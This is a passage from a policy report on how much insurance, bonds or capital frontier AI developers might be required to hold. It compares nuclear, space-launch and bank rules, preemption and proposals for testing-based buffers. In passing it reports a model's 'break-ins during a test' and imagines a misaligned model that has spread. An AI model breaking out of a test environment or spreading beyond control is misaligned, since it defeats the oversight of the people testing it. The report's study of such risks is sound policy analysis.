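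The FRONTIER Act as introduced contains a narrower liability shield for the licensed organisations that would assess the largest developers. Plaintiffs could sue them over a catastrophe only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence. A business that lost only money in a blackout could not collect from an assessor that had missed an obvious flaw, or from the assessor's insurer. Organisations may be unwilling to do the assessments without this protection, but it removes one of the few other sources of compensation for victims.

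### A self-regulatory body

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities dealers under SEC supervision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis and Google have all backed a similar body for frontier AI. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) sets out a version in which full-time experts paid by the industry would draft the rules and a government supervisor would approve them. The rules would bind every frontier developer with the force of law.

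Securities dealers must already keep a minimum of net capital, which is roughly their liquid assets minus their debts. The SEC sets the minimum, and FINRA checks compliance and can order an individual firm to hold more. Their authority comes from the Securities Exchange Act, in which Congress told the SEC to set financial responsibility standards for dealers. The rule mainly protects customers, whose claims appear in the dealer's books. A capital rule for AI developers would have to protect third parties, and no balance sheet would show the size of their claims.

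Thomas does not discuss capital, but his design could allow a capital rule. The supervisor could ask the body for a rule on a given subject by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. Thomas would limit the supervisor's edits to the subjects that the statute assigns to the body, to stop a politicised supervisor from taking over. A capital rule could follow within months if Congress listed financial responsibility among those subjects, but the supervisor could not add one if Congress listed only testing and safety practice.

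Under the courts' private nondelegation doctrine, a private body's rules cannot bind anyone until a government agency approves them, and some courts have indicated that the agency must also be able to change them. A mutual insurer owned by the developers would raise a similar problem if the law let it decide who could operate.

A capital rule would also test the body's independence, because members would vote on a requirement that could hurt a competitor. A $20 billion minimum in liquid assets, for example, would suit Google but could seriously harm OpenAI. Thomas would have members elect the industry's governors, and independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. Foreign developers would have to obey the rules but could not vote, so nobody on the board would represent them if members wanted to set a higher minimum for foreign developers.

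His funding plan might be more useful to victims than a capital rule. Companies that sell computing power would pay a levy and pass the cost on to their customers, including those who run foreign or open-weight models on American machines. Congress could use a similar levy to fill a compensation pool, raising money from the use of models whose developers it could not reach. The levy would have the same weakness as the state funds for leaking petrol tanks, since careful and careless developers would pay the same rate.

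### What the White House can do alone

Thomas thinks a full version of this body needs a statute, but the president could start a voluntary one under the Defense Production Act and make government contracts conditional on its standards. Those standards could require insurance, but only from developers that wanted to sell to the government.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary too, and Tam lists it among the industry-led safeguards the administration has favoured. Separately, Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A safety audit examines how a developer manages danger and does not assess whether it could pay victims.

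In June 2026 the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, then lifted the restrictions after informal negotiations. With that leverage, officials could also have asked for a bond. But a bond Anthropic agreed to in order to restore its models would not have been a general rule, and its competitors would not have had to post one.

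### Congress or the states

Congress could impose a requirement nationwide and settle how it relates to state law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January 2027. That is short of the 60 senators needed to end a filibuster and well short of the two-thirds of both chambers needed to override a veto. President Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, suggesting he would not sign new AI rules. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings in areas of bipartisan interest but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

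States could impose a requirement without waiting for Congress. They have general power over public safety, they already require drivers to buy insurance, and the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 leaves most regulation of insurers to them. Lau and colleagues note that states may also move faster, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. New York would need only a short amendment adding proof of coverage to its disclosure statement. A state that set stricter requirements for Chinese developers than for American ones would face further constitutional limits.

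The main threat to a state requirement is federal preemption, in which an act of Congress overrides state law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models, where development means what a developer does before deployment. The override would have lasted three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A state could not have required a bond before training, though it might have been able to require one before release. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet but thought its preemption made it harmful on balance.

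The FRONTIER Act as introduced would override state duties on outside auditing, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. A simple bond requirement seems to fall outside all three. But the auditing section also covers any certification or approval that a state demands as a condition of releasing a model, if the demand relates to reducing catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that this includes a certificate of insurance, especially if the insurer had to inspect the developer's safety measures first.

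The revised bill, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would all let stronger state laws stand, while Anthropic's draft would override some state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. Until Congress decides, a state's requirement would be most likely to survive if it were purely financial and did not include inspections. But inspections are the part of an insurance mandate most likely to make developers more careful.

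## Nuclear power and space launch: how required cover is sized

A legislature that required AI developers to hold financial security would have to choose an amount. American law already sets amounts for two industries in which a single accident could harm thousands of bystanders. Nuclear operators must buy as much insurance as private insurers will sell them and share any larger loss among themselves. Rocket companies must cover the largest loss the government considers likely enough to count, up to a fixed limit.

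### Who pays after a nuclear accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power. The act limits what operators can owe the public and requires them to have money ready up to that limit. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the owner of each power station must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of American insurance companies. The average site pays about $1.5 million a year, or 0.3% of the coverage, far below the 6% to 10% that insurers might charge AI developers.

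If the damage exceeds $500 million, every operator in the country contributes, whoever caused the accident. Each owes up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in all for the country's 95 reactors. Operators owe these "retrospective premiums" only after an accident. If a court finds that claims may exceed the total, it can add a 5% surcharge. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether the victims get any further money. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that the act does not specify where that money would come from.

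Suppose an accident at one reactor causes $30 billion of damage.

| Source of money | Amount, $ billion | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insurance on the site | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Retrospective premiums from 95 reactors | 15.0 | 15.5 |
| 5% surcharge | 0.8 | 16.3 |
| Whatever Congress approves | up to 13.7 | 30.0 |

No operator has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so the industry would pay about $2.3 billion annually and reach its total limit in the seventh year. In the first year, victims could draw on roughly $2.8 billion, less than a tenth of their losses. The annual limit protects the other operators from a sudden bill, but it delays compensation for victims.

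The owner of the damaged reactor would pay $166 million in retrospective premiums and surcharge, about half a percent of the harm, and the owner of an undamaged reactor would pay the same. The act therefore does little to make the responsible company bear the cost of the accident, although that company would also lose its reactor.

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 is the largest test of US nuclear cover so far. Insurers had $140 million available. They gave evacuated families money for living expenses, paid more than 600 people and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, they had spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs.

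No American accident has used up the insurance on a site, so the retrospective premiums are untested. Three Mile Island is good evidence that the system pays quickly after a moderate accident, but weak evidence about a large one. The Congressional Research Service compares the American limits with the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which released radioactivity from three reactors and did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. If three reactors failed at one American site, each would trigger its own round of retrospective premiums, but the limit would still be only $47.8 billion.

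### An amount based on what insurers can supply

These figures depend on how much insurance is available and how many reactors are in the pool, not on how much harm a large reactor could do. The site limit is the most that American Nuclear Insurers will sell, and it rose from $140 million to $500 million because insurers could supply more. If ten reactors left the pool, the cover for an accident at any of the other 85 would fall by about $1.7 billion, although those reactors would be no safer.

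Reactors below 100 megawatts are an exception. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets their required cover with a formula based on capacity and the nearby population, which gives between $4.5 million and $74 million. The federal government covers damage above that until the total reaches $560 million. A company with a small reactor therefore buys less insurance than its larger competitors, and taxpayers start covering damage at a lower amount.

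The nuclear method helps a regulator who knows little about a new danger because it doesn't require a probability estimate or insurance that nobody sells. But it would work badly with only a handful of AI developers. If five developers each owed $158 million on top of a single $500 million policy, they would have about $1.3 billion for the $100 billion attack on the power grid. To cover all of it, each would have to owe almost $20 billion, compared with about $1 billion each if there were 95 developers.

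### An amount based on estimated risk

Two treaties make a country liable for damage that its space launches do to other countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025). If a private American rocket fell on a Mexican town, Mexico could claim compensation from the United States government. In 1988 Congress therefore required launch companies to carry insurance, and their policies must protect the government as well as the company.

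The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, sets the amount for each one. It calculates a maximum probable loss, defined in the eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* as the greatest loss that is reasonably expected to result from the launch. For harm to third parties, "reasonably expected" means a probability of at least one in ten million. For government property, and government staff involved in the launch, the threshold is one in 100,000. In symbols, the maximum probable loss to third parties is the largest L for which

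P(loss ≥ L) ≥ 1/10,000,000

FAA (2021) describes how its staff estimate the losses a launch accident could cause. A computer simulates thousands of accidents, covering each moment the rocket could fail and each way it could behave afterwards. For each accident, the program predicts where the fragments would land and how many people they would kill or seriously injure. Adding up the accidents' probabilities gives a curve showing the chance of at least a given number of casualties. The FAA values each casualty at $3 million and estimates damage to buildings from a similar curve.

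A hypothetical rocket might produce these figures.

| Casualties | Chance per launch |
| --- | --- |
| 1 or more | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 or more | 1 in 1 million |
| 30 or more | 1 in 10 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 200 million |

The company would need cover for 30 casualties, or $90 million, plus an amount for property damage. An accident with 100 casualties is possible, but its probability is below the threshold, so the company doesn't have to insure against it. A company that moved its launches farther from towns would make casualties less likely and need less cover. Under the nuclear formula, making a large reactor safer doesn't reduce the cover its operator needs.

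The threshold was a policy choice. In 1996 officials considered one in a million, but concluded that no harm to the public from a launch at a federal site would be that likely, so the required cover would have been zero. They chose one in ten million because they thought Congress wanted companies to carry some insurance. An advisory committee drawn largely from the industry wants to move to one in a million, according to the FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024). For the hypothetical rocket, that would cut the cover to $30 million.

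The committee argues that about 1,000 American launches since 1986 have not injured any uninvolved member of the public. That record is weak evidence about events this rare. Even if one launch in 500 injured a bystander, there would be about a one-in-seven chance of 1,000 launches without an injury. The FAA's estimates are credible mainly because engineers understand how a rocket breaks up and where its pieces fall.

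The $3 million value dates from the 1980s, and researchers hired by the FAA suggested roughly doubling it. The committee objected that the required cover would rise almost in proportion and that insurance might become too expensive for new companies. It also complained that the FAA had refused it full access to a contractor's reports on the simulations, so launch companies could not check the numbers that determined their premiums.

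### The cap and the government's share

However large the estimate, a launch company never has to carry more than $500 million of insurance for third-party claims and $100 million for government property, and the requirement is lower if the world market cannot supply that much at a reasonable cost. Requirements are often around $100 million. The FAA's *Commercial Space Transportation License* (2024) for Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, required $500 million for the flight and $48 million for ground preparations. For the most dangerous launches, the risk-based method therefore gives the same $500 million as the method based on insurers' capacity.

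The government may pay claims above the required cover, up to a limit of $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or about $3 billion in 2016 dollars. The company is responsible for anything beyond that limit. The government pays only if Congress provides the money, and it does not cover harm caused by the company's wilful misconduct. The statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements* (2026), applies to licences whose applications are complete by 30 September 2028. SpaceNews reports that Congress extended this deadline from 2025 in a defence bill.

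This last step greatly changes how much the responsible company stands to lose. The table compares a $30 billion accident in each industry, assuming the nuclear operator owns one reactor and using the 2016 value of the government's share for rockets.

| Who pays, $ billion | Reactor | Rocket |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private insurers | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The responsible company | 0.2 | 26.5 |
| Other companies in the industry | 15.6 | 0 |
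| Government, if Congress agrees | 13.7 | 3.0 |

Few rocket companies could pay $26.5 billion, so victims of a small company's accident would probably collect little more than $3.5 billion. SpaceX, with the proceeds of its June share sale, might well be able to pay in full. The launch rule thus preserves a rich company's incentive to avoid the worst accidents, while the nuclear rule gives victims a much larger guaranteed sum whichever company is responsible.

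The launch rule is also strict about the quality of the insurance. The company must file proof of insurance at least 30 days before a launch, with its broker's opinion that the policy complies. The insurer remains bound even if the company goes bankrupt or stops paying premiums. If the company breaches the policy's terms, it can lose its own cover, but the other insured parties, including the government, keep theirs. The rules on bankruptcy and unpaid premiums would suit AI developers, whose policies could otherwise lapse before a victim claimed. The period of cover would be too short, because for an orbital launch it usually ends about 30 days after the rocket lifts off or releases its payload, while people may use a released AI model for years.

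### Trying the launch method on a frontier model

Suppose a regulator wanted one year of cover for a frontier model, adopted the FAA's threshold of one in ten million, and received estimates from two teams of experts. The probabilities below are invented, and the losses repeat earlier examples where possible.

| Event during the year | Loss, $ billion | Team A's estimate | Team B's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
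| Criminals commit fraud with AI agents | 0.2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Attack on a power grid | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Engineered pandemic as costly as the coronavirus | 16,000 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 5 million |
| Required cover, $ billion | | 100 | 16,000 |

The teams disagree only about whether the pandemic is slightly more or slightly less likely than the threshold, but that disagreement multiplies the required cover by 160. Team B estimates that the pandemic adds only about $3 million a year to the expected harm, compared with $1 billion from the power-grid attack, yet the pandemic alone determines the required cover.

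Nobody can estimate the probability of the rare, very large events. The size of the losses is easier to estimate, since past disasters give at least a rough scale. But to work out the chance of the pandemic, the regulator would need to know how many people might attempt it, how much the model would help them, and how often the developer's safeguards and everyone else's would fail. This is harder than estimating the risk from falling debris, because attackers change their methods in response to safeguards and each new model has different abilities.

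A higher threshold would help a little. At one in 1,000, the pandemic is excluded and both teams arrive at $100 billion. But the result then depends much more on the estimate for the power-grid attack. The developer needs $100 billion of cover if the regulator puts the chance of that attack at one in 500, and $200 million if it puts the chance at one in 2,000. Experts could easily disagree by that much about an attack that has never happened.

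Under the launch rule's $500 million cap, the developer would buy $500 million of insurance whichever team was right, because both teams' estimates are far above the cap. The cap would therefore hide the disagreement without resolving it. The method is more promising for the fraud in the table, because such cases happen often enough to count and a developer that reduced them could earn a lower requirement. For catastrophes, a regulator would have to base the requirement on how much cover insurers and developers can supply, as the nuclear rules do.

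### Copying the nuclear system

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes nuclear-style rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might identify them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the kind of weapon involved or the target, such as a power grid. He would make the developer's liability for these events strict, exclusive and limited, and require insurance.

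Exclusive liability would mean that only the developer owed damages, not the cloud company that hosted the model or the business that used it. Insurers could then commit more money to the developer, because a single disaster would not produce claims on dozens of other clients' policies. The limit on liability would keep premiums affordable. Price-Anderson has all three features in some form. Operators assume all liability, and after a severe release of radioactivity they must give up most of their legal defences.

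Trout expects a single insurer to do some of a regulator's work, as he does in his later proposal for a mandate, and his main evidence is the nuclear industry. American Nuclear Insurers employs specialised engineers who inspect power stations, and it shares their recommendations with its policyholders. Operators also inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which their mutual insurer requires them to join. The institute once helped get a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by taking warnings they had ignored to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

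Most of this is an argument for a single insurer and for inspections, and a government could have both without limiting liability. The liability limit is the most disputed part of the nuclear system. Critics described by the Congressional Research Service call it an unjustified subsidy that makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is, because operators pay neither damages nor premiums for the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get a guaranteed source of money and that the system has cost taxpayers little. Both points are true, but the low cost depends on there having been no large accident, so it does not show that the promise is free.

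Trout answers that bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose. If the legal limit on liability is well above the company's wealth, and the company must insure up to that limit, more money is at stake than before. For the hypothetical developer with $10 billion, a $50 billion limit and a matching policy would let victims of the power-grid attack collect $50 billion instead of $10 billion, if an insurer could be found.

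The same limit has the opposite effect on a rich developer. Anthropic may have had over $200 billion after its share sale in November, so without a limit it could pay for all the damage from the $100 billion attack. Spending $300 million on security that halves the 1% chance of the attack would then reduce its expected liability by $500 million. With a $50 billion limit, the reduction would be only $250 million, less than the security costs. Trout's argument was stronger in 2024, when most AI start-ups could not have paid a large judgment. A legislature could now avoid the problem by setting each developer's limit above its wealth, or by requiring insurance up to a fixed amount without limiting liability.

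Trout would leave the losses that no insurer can cover to a government programme. This creates what Trout elsewhere calls charity hazard, in which a company takes less care because it expects the government to pay. Both the nuclear and launch rules make Congress vote after the accident, which leaves some doubt about the rescue, but the doubt may be small because few members would want to refuse money to thousands of victims. Charging developers for the backstop in advance would reduce the subsidy, but setting the fee would require estimating the same probabilities that made the launch method unworkable for AI.

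Another response is to punish carelessness directly. The Department of Energy promises to pay all the damages that its nuclear contractors owe, up to $16.6 billion per accident, so liability gives the contractors almost no financial reason to avoid harming the public. Instead, the department can fine them for breaking safety rules, and their staff can face criminal charges for knowing and wilful violations. A government that promised to cover AI catastrophes would need inspectors who could find such violations before an accident.

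### Foreign owners of American reactors

For most of the industry's history, the United States didn't let foreign companies control a power reactor. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 bars the Nuclear Regulatory Commission from licensing any applicant that it knows or has reason to believe is owned, controlled or dominated by a foreign person, company or government. K&L Gates' *New Nuclear Regulations Expand Opportunities for Foreign Ownership and Investment* (2026) describes how a plan for new reactors at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland collapsed after the American partner withdrew, leaving only the French company EDF. The law treated companies from France, an American ally with a large nuclear industry, the same as companies from China.

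The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 introduced an exception to the ban on foreign ownership of nuclear reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's new rule, in the Federal Register (2026), lifts the ban for owners from India and 36 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich democracies. Turkey belongs to the OECD but is not on the list, because its defence procurement agency was under American sanctions on the day the act became law. The commission confirmed that the rule would take effect on 7 July 2026 (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2026). Owners from other countries, including China and Russia, still face the ban.

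Being on the list only makes an owner eligible. The commission must also find that a licence would not harm national security or public health and safety. The Breakthrough Institute's *Allowing Foreign Ownership of Nuclear Generation Is a Net Positive* supports the rule but points out that the commission has never published a method for this review, so an applicant cannot tell how much its home country will count against it. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that the ban still applies to plants that reprocess spent fuel or produce plutonium, where the security risk is greater.

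The rule does not settle how to treat a company with owners from several countries. The exception covers companies incorporated in a listed country, so a Chinese investor might try to buy a reactor through an Irish subsidiary. It is unclear whether the exception would apply, and the security review would probably have to identify the arrangement. The imagined AI developer with American shareholders, Chinese founders and a Cayman Islands registration would raise the same problem.

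A company's national origin affects whether it may operate a reactor, but not how much cover it needs. A French owner would carry the same $500 million policy as an American one and owe the same retrospective premiums. Launch rules are similar. Anyone who launches from the United States needs a licence, and so do American citizens who launch abroad. Officials consider national security and foreign policy when they review the application, but the required insurance depends on the rocket and its route.

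This separation makes sense because extra money would not remove a security risk. A larger bond would compensate more victims of a reactor accident, but it would not stop a hostile government from learning how the plant works or shutting it down. Likewise, if officials fear that Beijing could direct a Chinese AI developer, a licence or a ban addresses that fear more directly than a higher reserve. A higher reserve makes more sense if they worry that victims could not collect from a company whose assets are in China.

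The launch rules do take location into account. They allow a foreign insurer to provide the cover if it has a recognised reputation, agrees to answer to an American court and appoints an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. A regulator could offer the same terms to a Chinese insurer that covered a Chinese AI developer. But an American court's judgment would be worth much less if the insurer kept its assets in China, and the launch rules do not require foreign insurers to hold any in the United States.

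## Banks: risk-based capital and extra rules for foreign banks

Bank regulators examine a bank's books, estimate how much each part of the business could lose, and make shareholders put up enough money to absorb the losses. Nuclear and launch regulators decide how much cover an operator needs without considering how much it owns. Bank regulators also require large foreign banks to keep capital inside the United States, and the nuclear and launch rules have no similar requirement.

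### How a capital ratio works

A bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. The riskier an asset, the more of its value counts.

| Asset | Value, $ billion | Risk weight | Risk-weighted value, $ billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government bonds | 40 | 0% | 0 |
| Mortgages | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Loans to companies | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Total | 100 | | 40 |

If this bank owes $96 billion, it has $4 billion of capital and a ratio of 10%. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes international standards, sets a minimum of 8%, and national regulators add buffers on top. If the bank sells $10 billion of bonds and lends the money to companies, its risk-weighted assets rise to $50 billion and its ratio falls to 8%, although its capital is the same. To meet the buffers, it now has to raise capital or take less risk elsewhere.

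A flat $20 billion minimum for AI developers would not rise with risk, so a developer could release a far more dangerous model without having to post more security. Weighting assets by risk would not help much, since the danger a developer poses to third parties doesn't come from the bonds or data centres it owns. The closest equivalent in banking is capital for operational risk.

### Capital for fraud, lawsuits and system failures

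The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* defines operational risk as the risk of loss from failed internal processes, people and systems, or from outside events. The definition includes fines, punitive damages and private settlements, so a $100 billion judgment over the attack on the power grid would count.

The calculation starts with the business indicator, a measure of income averaged over three years. It adds up interest and dividends, fees for services, and trading gains or losses. Regulators apply rates to it in bands, as with income tax: 12% on the first €1 billion, 15% on the next €29 billion and 18% on anything above €30 billion. A bank with an indicator of €20 billion gets

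(1 × 12%) + (19 × 15%) = €2.97 billion

The second step adjusts this baseline for the bank's own history. The loss component, LC, is 15 times the bank's average yearly operational losses over the past ten years. With the baseline written as BIC, the multiplier, as Canada's bank regulator sets it out in OSFI's *Capital Adequacy Requirements (CAR)* (2023), is

ln(e − 1 + (LC / BIC)^0.8)

The required capital is the baseline times the multiplier. For the bank with an indicator of €20 billion, it varies with past losses as follows.

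| Average yearly loss | Multiplier | Required capital, € billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.54 | 1.6 |
| €100 million | 0.83 | 2.5 |
| €198 million | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| €400 million | 1.25 | 3.7 |
| €10 billion | 3.21 | 9.5 |

The last row shows a bank that lost €100 billion in one year and nothing in the other nine. Its requirement rises about sixfold, from €1.6 billion to €9.5 billion, but that is still less than a tenth of the loss, because the logarithm reduces the effect of large losses. The increase also comes only after the loss. The formula suits losses that happen every year and vary moderately between banks.

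Countries may ignore past losses by fixing the multiplier at 1. ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* shows that Australia does this, while Canada counts past losses. The largest American banks currently calculate their capital ratios twice, once with their own models, and must meet the stricter result. A March 2026 proposal would replace this with a single standardised calculation and cut these banks' requirement for top-quality capital by about 4.8%, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*.

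In 2023, regulators had instead proposed an increase, which they estimated at 16%, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The new rules were still not final on 1 December 2026. Michelle Bowman, who heads supervision at the Federal Reserve (the Fed), expects to finish them before the end of the year, according to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026). Both American proposals were meant to carry out the same international standard, so even with decades of data, the amount of capital required remains partly a political choice.

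### An AI developer in the formula

Revenue is the obvious business indicator for a developer, but a three-year average would understate the current size of a company growing as fast as the leading AI firms. If a developer earned $2 billion, $10 billion and $48 billion in successive years, its average would be $20 billion and its baseline $2.97 billion. Based on the latest year alone, the baseline would be $7.71 billion. Revenue is also a poor measure of the reach of a model that anyone can download free. A developer of open-weight models might have a tiny indicator and hundreds of millions of users.

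The loss record is a bigger problem. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement is a type of loss that banks must count. For a developer with an indicator of $20 billion and no other loss in ten years, it averages $150 million a year. The formula leaves the requirement unchanged at an average of $198 million, so it would lower this developer's requirement by about 8%, to $2.7 billion. A regulator could also learn almost nothing from a copyright case about the chance of an attack on a power grid.

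The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* also counts a bank's own losses, not the harm to other people, and normally leaves out events that cost the bank less than €20,000. If OpenAI paid nobody after its model's break-ins during a test, a similar record might omit the incident. A regulator would have to count near misses separately, much as Weil would have courts account for them through punitive damages.

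In Canada, a bank without ten years of good data cannot use a multiplier below 1, but the regulator can still raise its requirement if its short record looks bad. A similar rule would work well for AI developers, which are too young for a lack of disasters to justify a lower requirement.

Bank rules also cover commitments that do not appear on a balance sheet, and Anthropic's computing contracts raise the same problem. American banks currently hold no capital against credit lines that they can cancel at any time. The March proposal would count 10% of the unused amount when setting capital requirements. Banks say this could make them cut back on credit cards, while regulators reply that a bank might not cancel the lines in a crisis (Portfolio). A capital rule for AI could treat contracts for computing power the same way. Anthropic's largely cancellable deal with xAI would then count for up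 to about $8.5 billion, and its firm commitments could count in full.

### What bank capital is for

Bank capital mainly protects depositors, other creditors and the financial system. A bank's failure itself causes harm, because depositors lose access to their money and other banks do not get paid. When an AI developer causes harm, third parties suffer before the company fails, if it fails at all. A rule that keeps a developer in business may therefore do little for its victims, who would share whatever is left with its lenders if it failed.

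Ordinary business losses also use up capital. At the rate of its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI would use up $20 billion of capital in less than six months, even without an accident. It would have to keep raising money to stay above the minimum, which is what a bank regulator wants from a loss-making bank. But a trust fund that the company could not spend on chips would be worth more to victims.

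Some banks are "too big to fail", meaning they are so large or connected that a government would probably rescue them. If lenders expect a rescue, they lend cheaply and worry less about risk. Regulators therefore require the most important banks to hold extra capital. American law at first applied its stricter rules for large banks to those with at least $50 billion in assets. Congress later raised the threshold to $250 billion but let the Fed apply the rules from $100 billion, according to a proposal on the capital surcharge in the Federal Register (2026).

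The same reasoning could apply to a few AI developers. Chip makers and cloud companies have built their plans around Anthropic's promised spending, so its collapse would hurt them badly, and officials might step in. A surcharge would make the company pay something for that implicit protection. This reason for holding capital is separate from liability to third parties, and regulators would need different evidence to set the surcharge.

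### Buffers made of testing instead of money

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a scheme modeled on bank regulation. Its "buffers" are safety testing, independent audits and limits on what a model may do, rather than money. The scheme covers models that developers use internally, which are often more capable and less regulated than the ones they sell.

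Three measures determine how large the buffer must be. Effective compute-at-risk stands in for risk-weighted assets:

compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the computing power used in training. A rates the model's autonomy, and R rates how many users and systems it can affect. Both range from 0 to 1 and are relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models in the industry, respectively.

Mehta gives the example of a hypothetical research assistant trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Multiplying that by the best estimates of A and R, 0.70 and 0.15, gives 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the company has disclosed only part of what the model can access, so the regulator uses the upper ends of the ranges, 0.85 and 0.25, and gets 6.4 × 10²⁵. The incomplete disclosure therefore moves the assistant into the strictest tier, which has an illustrative boundary of 5 × 10²⁵.

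The second measure is red-team hours, the time experts spend attacking the model to find its weaknesses. Hours count for less if the testers work for the developer or cannot inspect the model's internals.

| Testers | Hours worked | Independence | Access | Hours counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
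| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 counted hours. The company could make up the shortfall with about 1,370 more hours from its own staff, or with 412 hours from the government institute if it gave the institute full access, which is a sensible incentive to do so. The third measure, an alignment score, rates how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. The model scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75, so the company must cut it off from most of the network, stop it writing to software that feeds the company's products, freeze its number of users and pay for an independent evaluation.

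These controls apply whatever the company's managers believe about the danger, which addresses Trout's worry about founders who underestimate it. But the scheme provides no compensation, and the power-grid victims could still claim only against the developer's own money.

Companies could also game the measures. Banks did this with their own risk models, and the Basel Committee responded by requiring a bank's own figure for risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of the standard figure. Mehta proposes using standard tables to score autonomy and reach, publishing both the company's figure and the standard one, and requiring outside audits.

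Because the scale is relative, the assistant's upper score for autonomy might also fall if a competitor released a much more autonomous model. If it fell from 0.85 to 0.60, the assistant's compute-at-risk would drop to 4.5 × 10²⁵, and it would leave the strictest tier even though it had not changed. Mehta's partial remedy is to tighten requirements across the industry when capabilities rise quickly, but a regulator would have to do this every time the frontier moved.

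Mehta also lists limits of the comparison with banks. Auditors can check a bank's balance sheet because assets must equal debts plus capital, but nothing similar constrains a capability score. Investors constantly reprice a bank's risk, and central banks can lend to a bank in trouble, but nobody could do the equivalent for a misaligned model that had spread. Mehta accepts that ratios and tiers might give false assurance and proposes testing them first in pilot exercises.

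### A reserve on revenue

Another proposal, modelled on risk management at trading firms, would have AI developers hold financial reserves equal to a percentage of their revenue from model use, with the percentage rising as the danger increases. After the 2008 crisis, regulators strengthened the teams that limit what traders may risk. The proponent, a former trader, thinks safety researchers at AI developers lack those teams' independence, partly because their employers pay them in shares.

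| Kind of model | Reserve, % of revenue | Reserve on $35 billion of revenue, $ billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specialised, with mostly verified outputs | 1–3 | 0.35–1.05 |
| General, with outside audits passed | 5–10 | 1.75–3.5 |
| Highly capable, with reasoning nobody can verify | 20–35 or more | 7–12.25 or more |

Moving from the bottom row to the middle row would free $3.5 billion to $10.5 billion of the developer's reserve. If shareholders expect a 10% return and the reserve earns 4%, freeing that money is worth $210 million to $630 million a year to the developer. The upper end of that range would pay for the $300 million of security against the power-grid attack.

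A critic objected that banks hold capital because they create direct financial risks, while people who worry about AI mostly fear extinction and lost livelihoods. AI developers do not lend to anyone, so any financial damage they do is indirect. The proponent agreed that those dangers matter more but replied that money is a tool policymakers control. The proponent also argued that fines would work less well because no company would voluntarily set money aside for them.

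The objection is strong against the idea that the reserve would cover the harm. It is weaker against using the reserve as an incentive, since the reserve costs the developer money every year whether or not any harm occurs. The sorting of models is the weak point, because the table relies heavily on formal proof that outputs are correct. Proof works well for mathematics and some software, but it cannot establish whether someone asking about a power grid's control system is an engineer or an attacker. A percentage of revenue would again be close to zero for a free model.

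### How the United States treats foreign banks

A foreign bank can enter the United States through a branch, which is legally part of the parent, or through a subsidiary, which is a separate American company. A branch has no capital of its own. A federally licensed branch must deposit assets with an American bank, generally worth at least 5% of what the branch owes to outsiders. States set their own rules for the branches they license.

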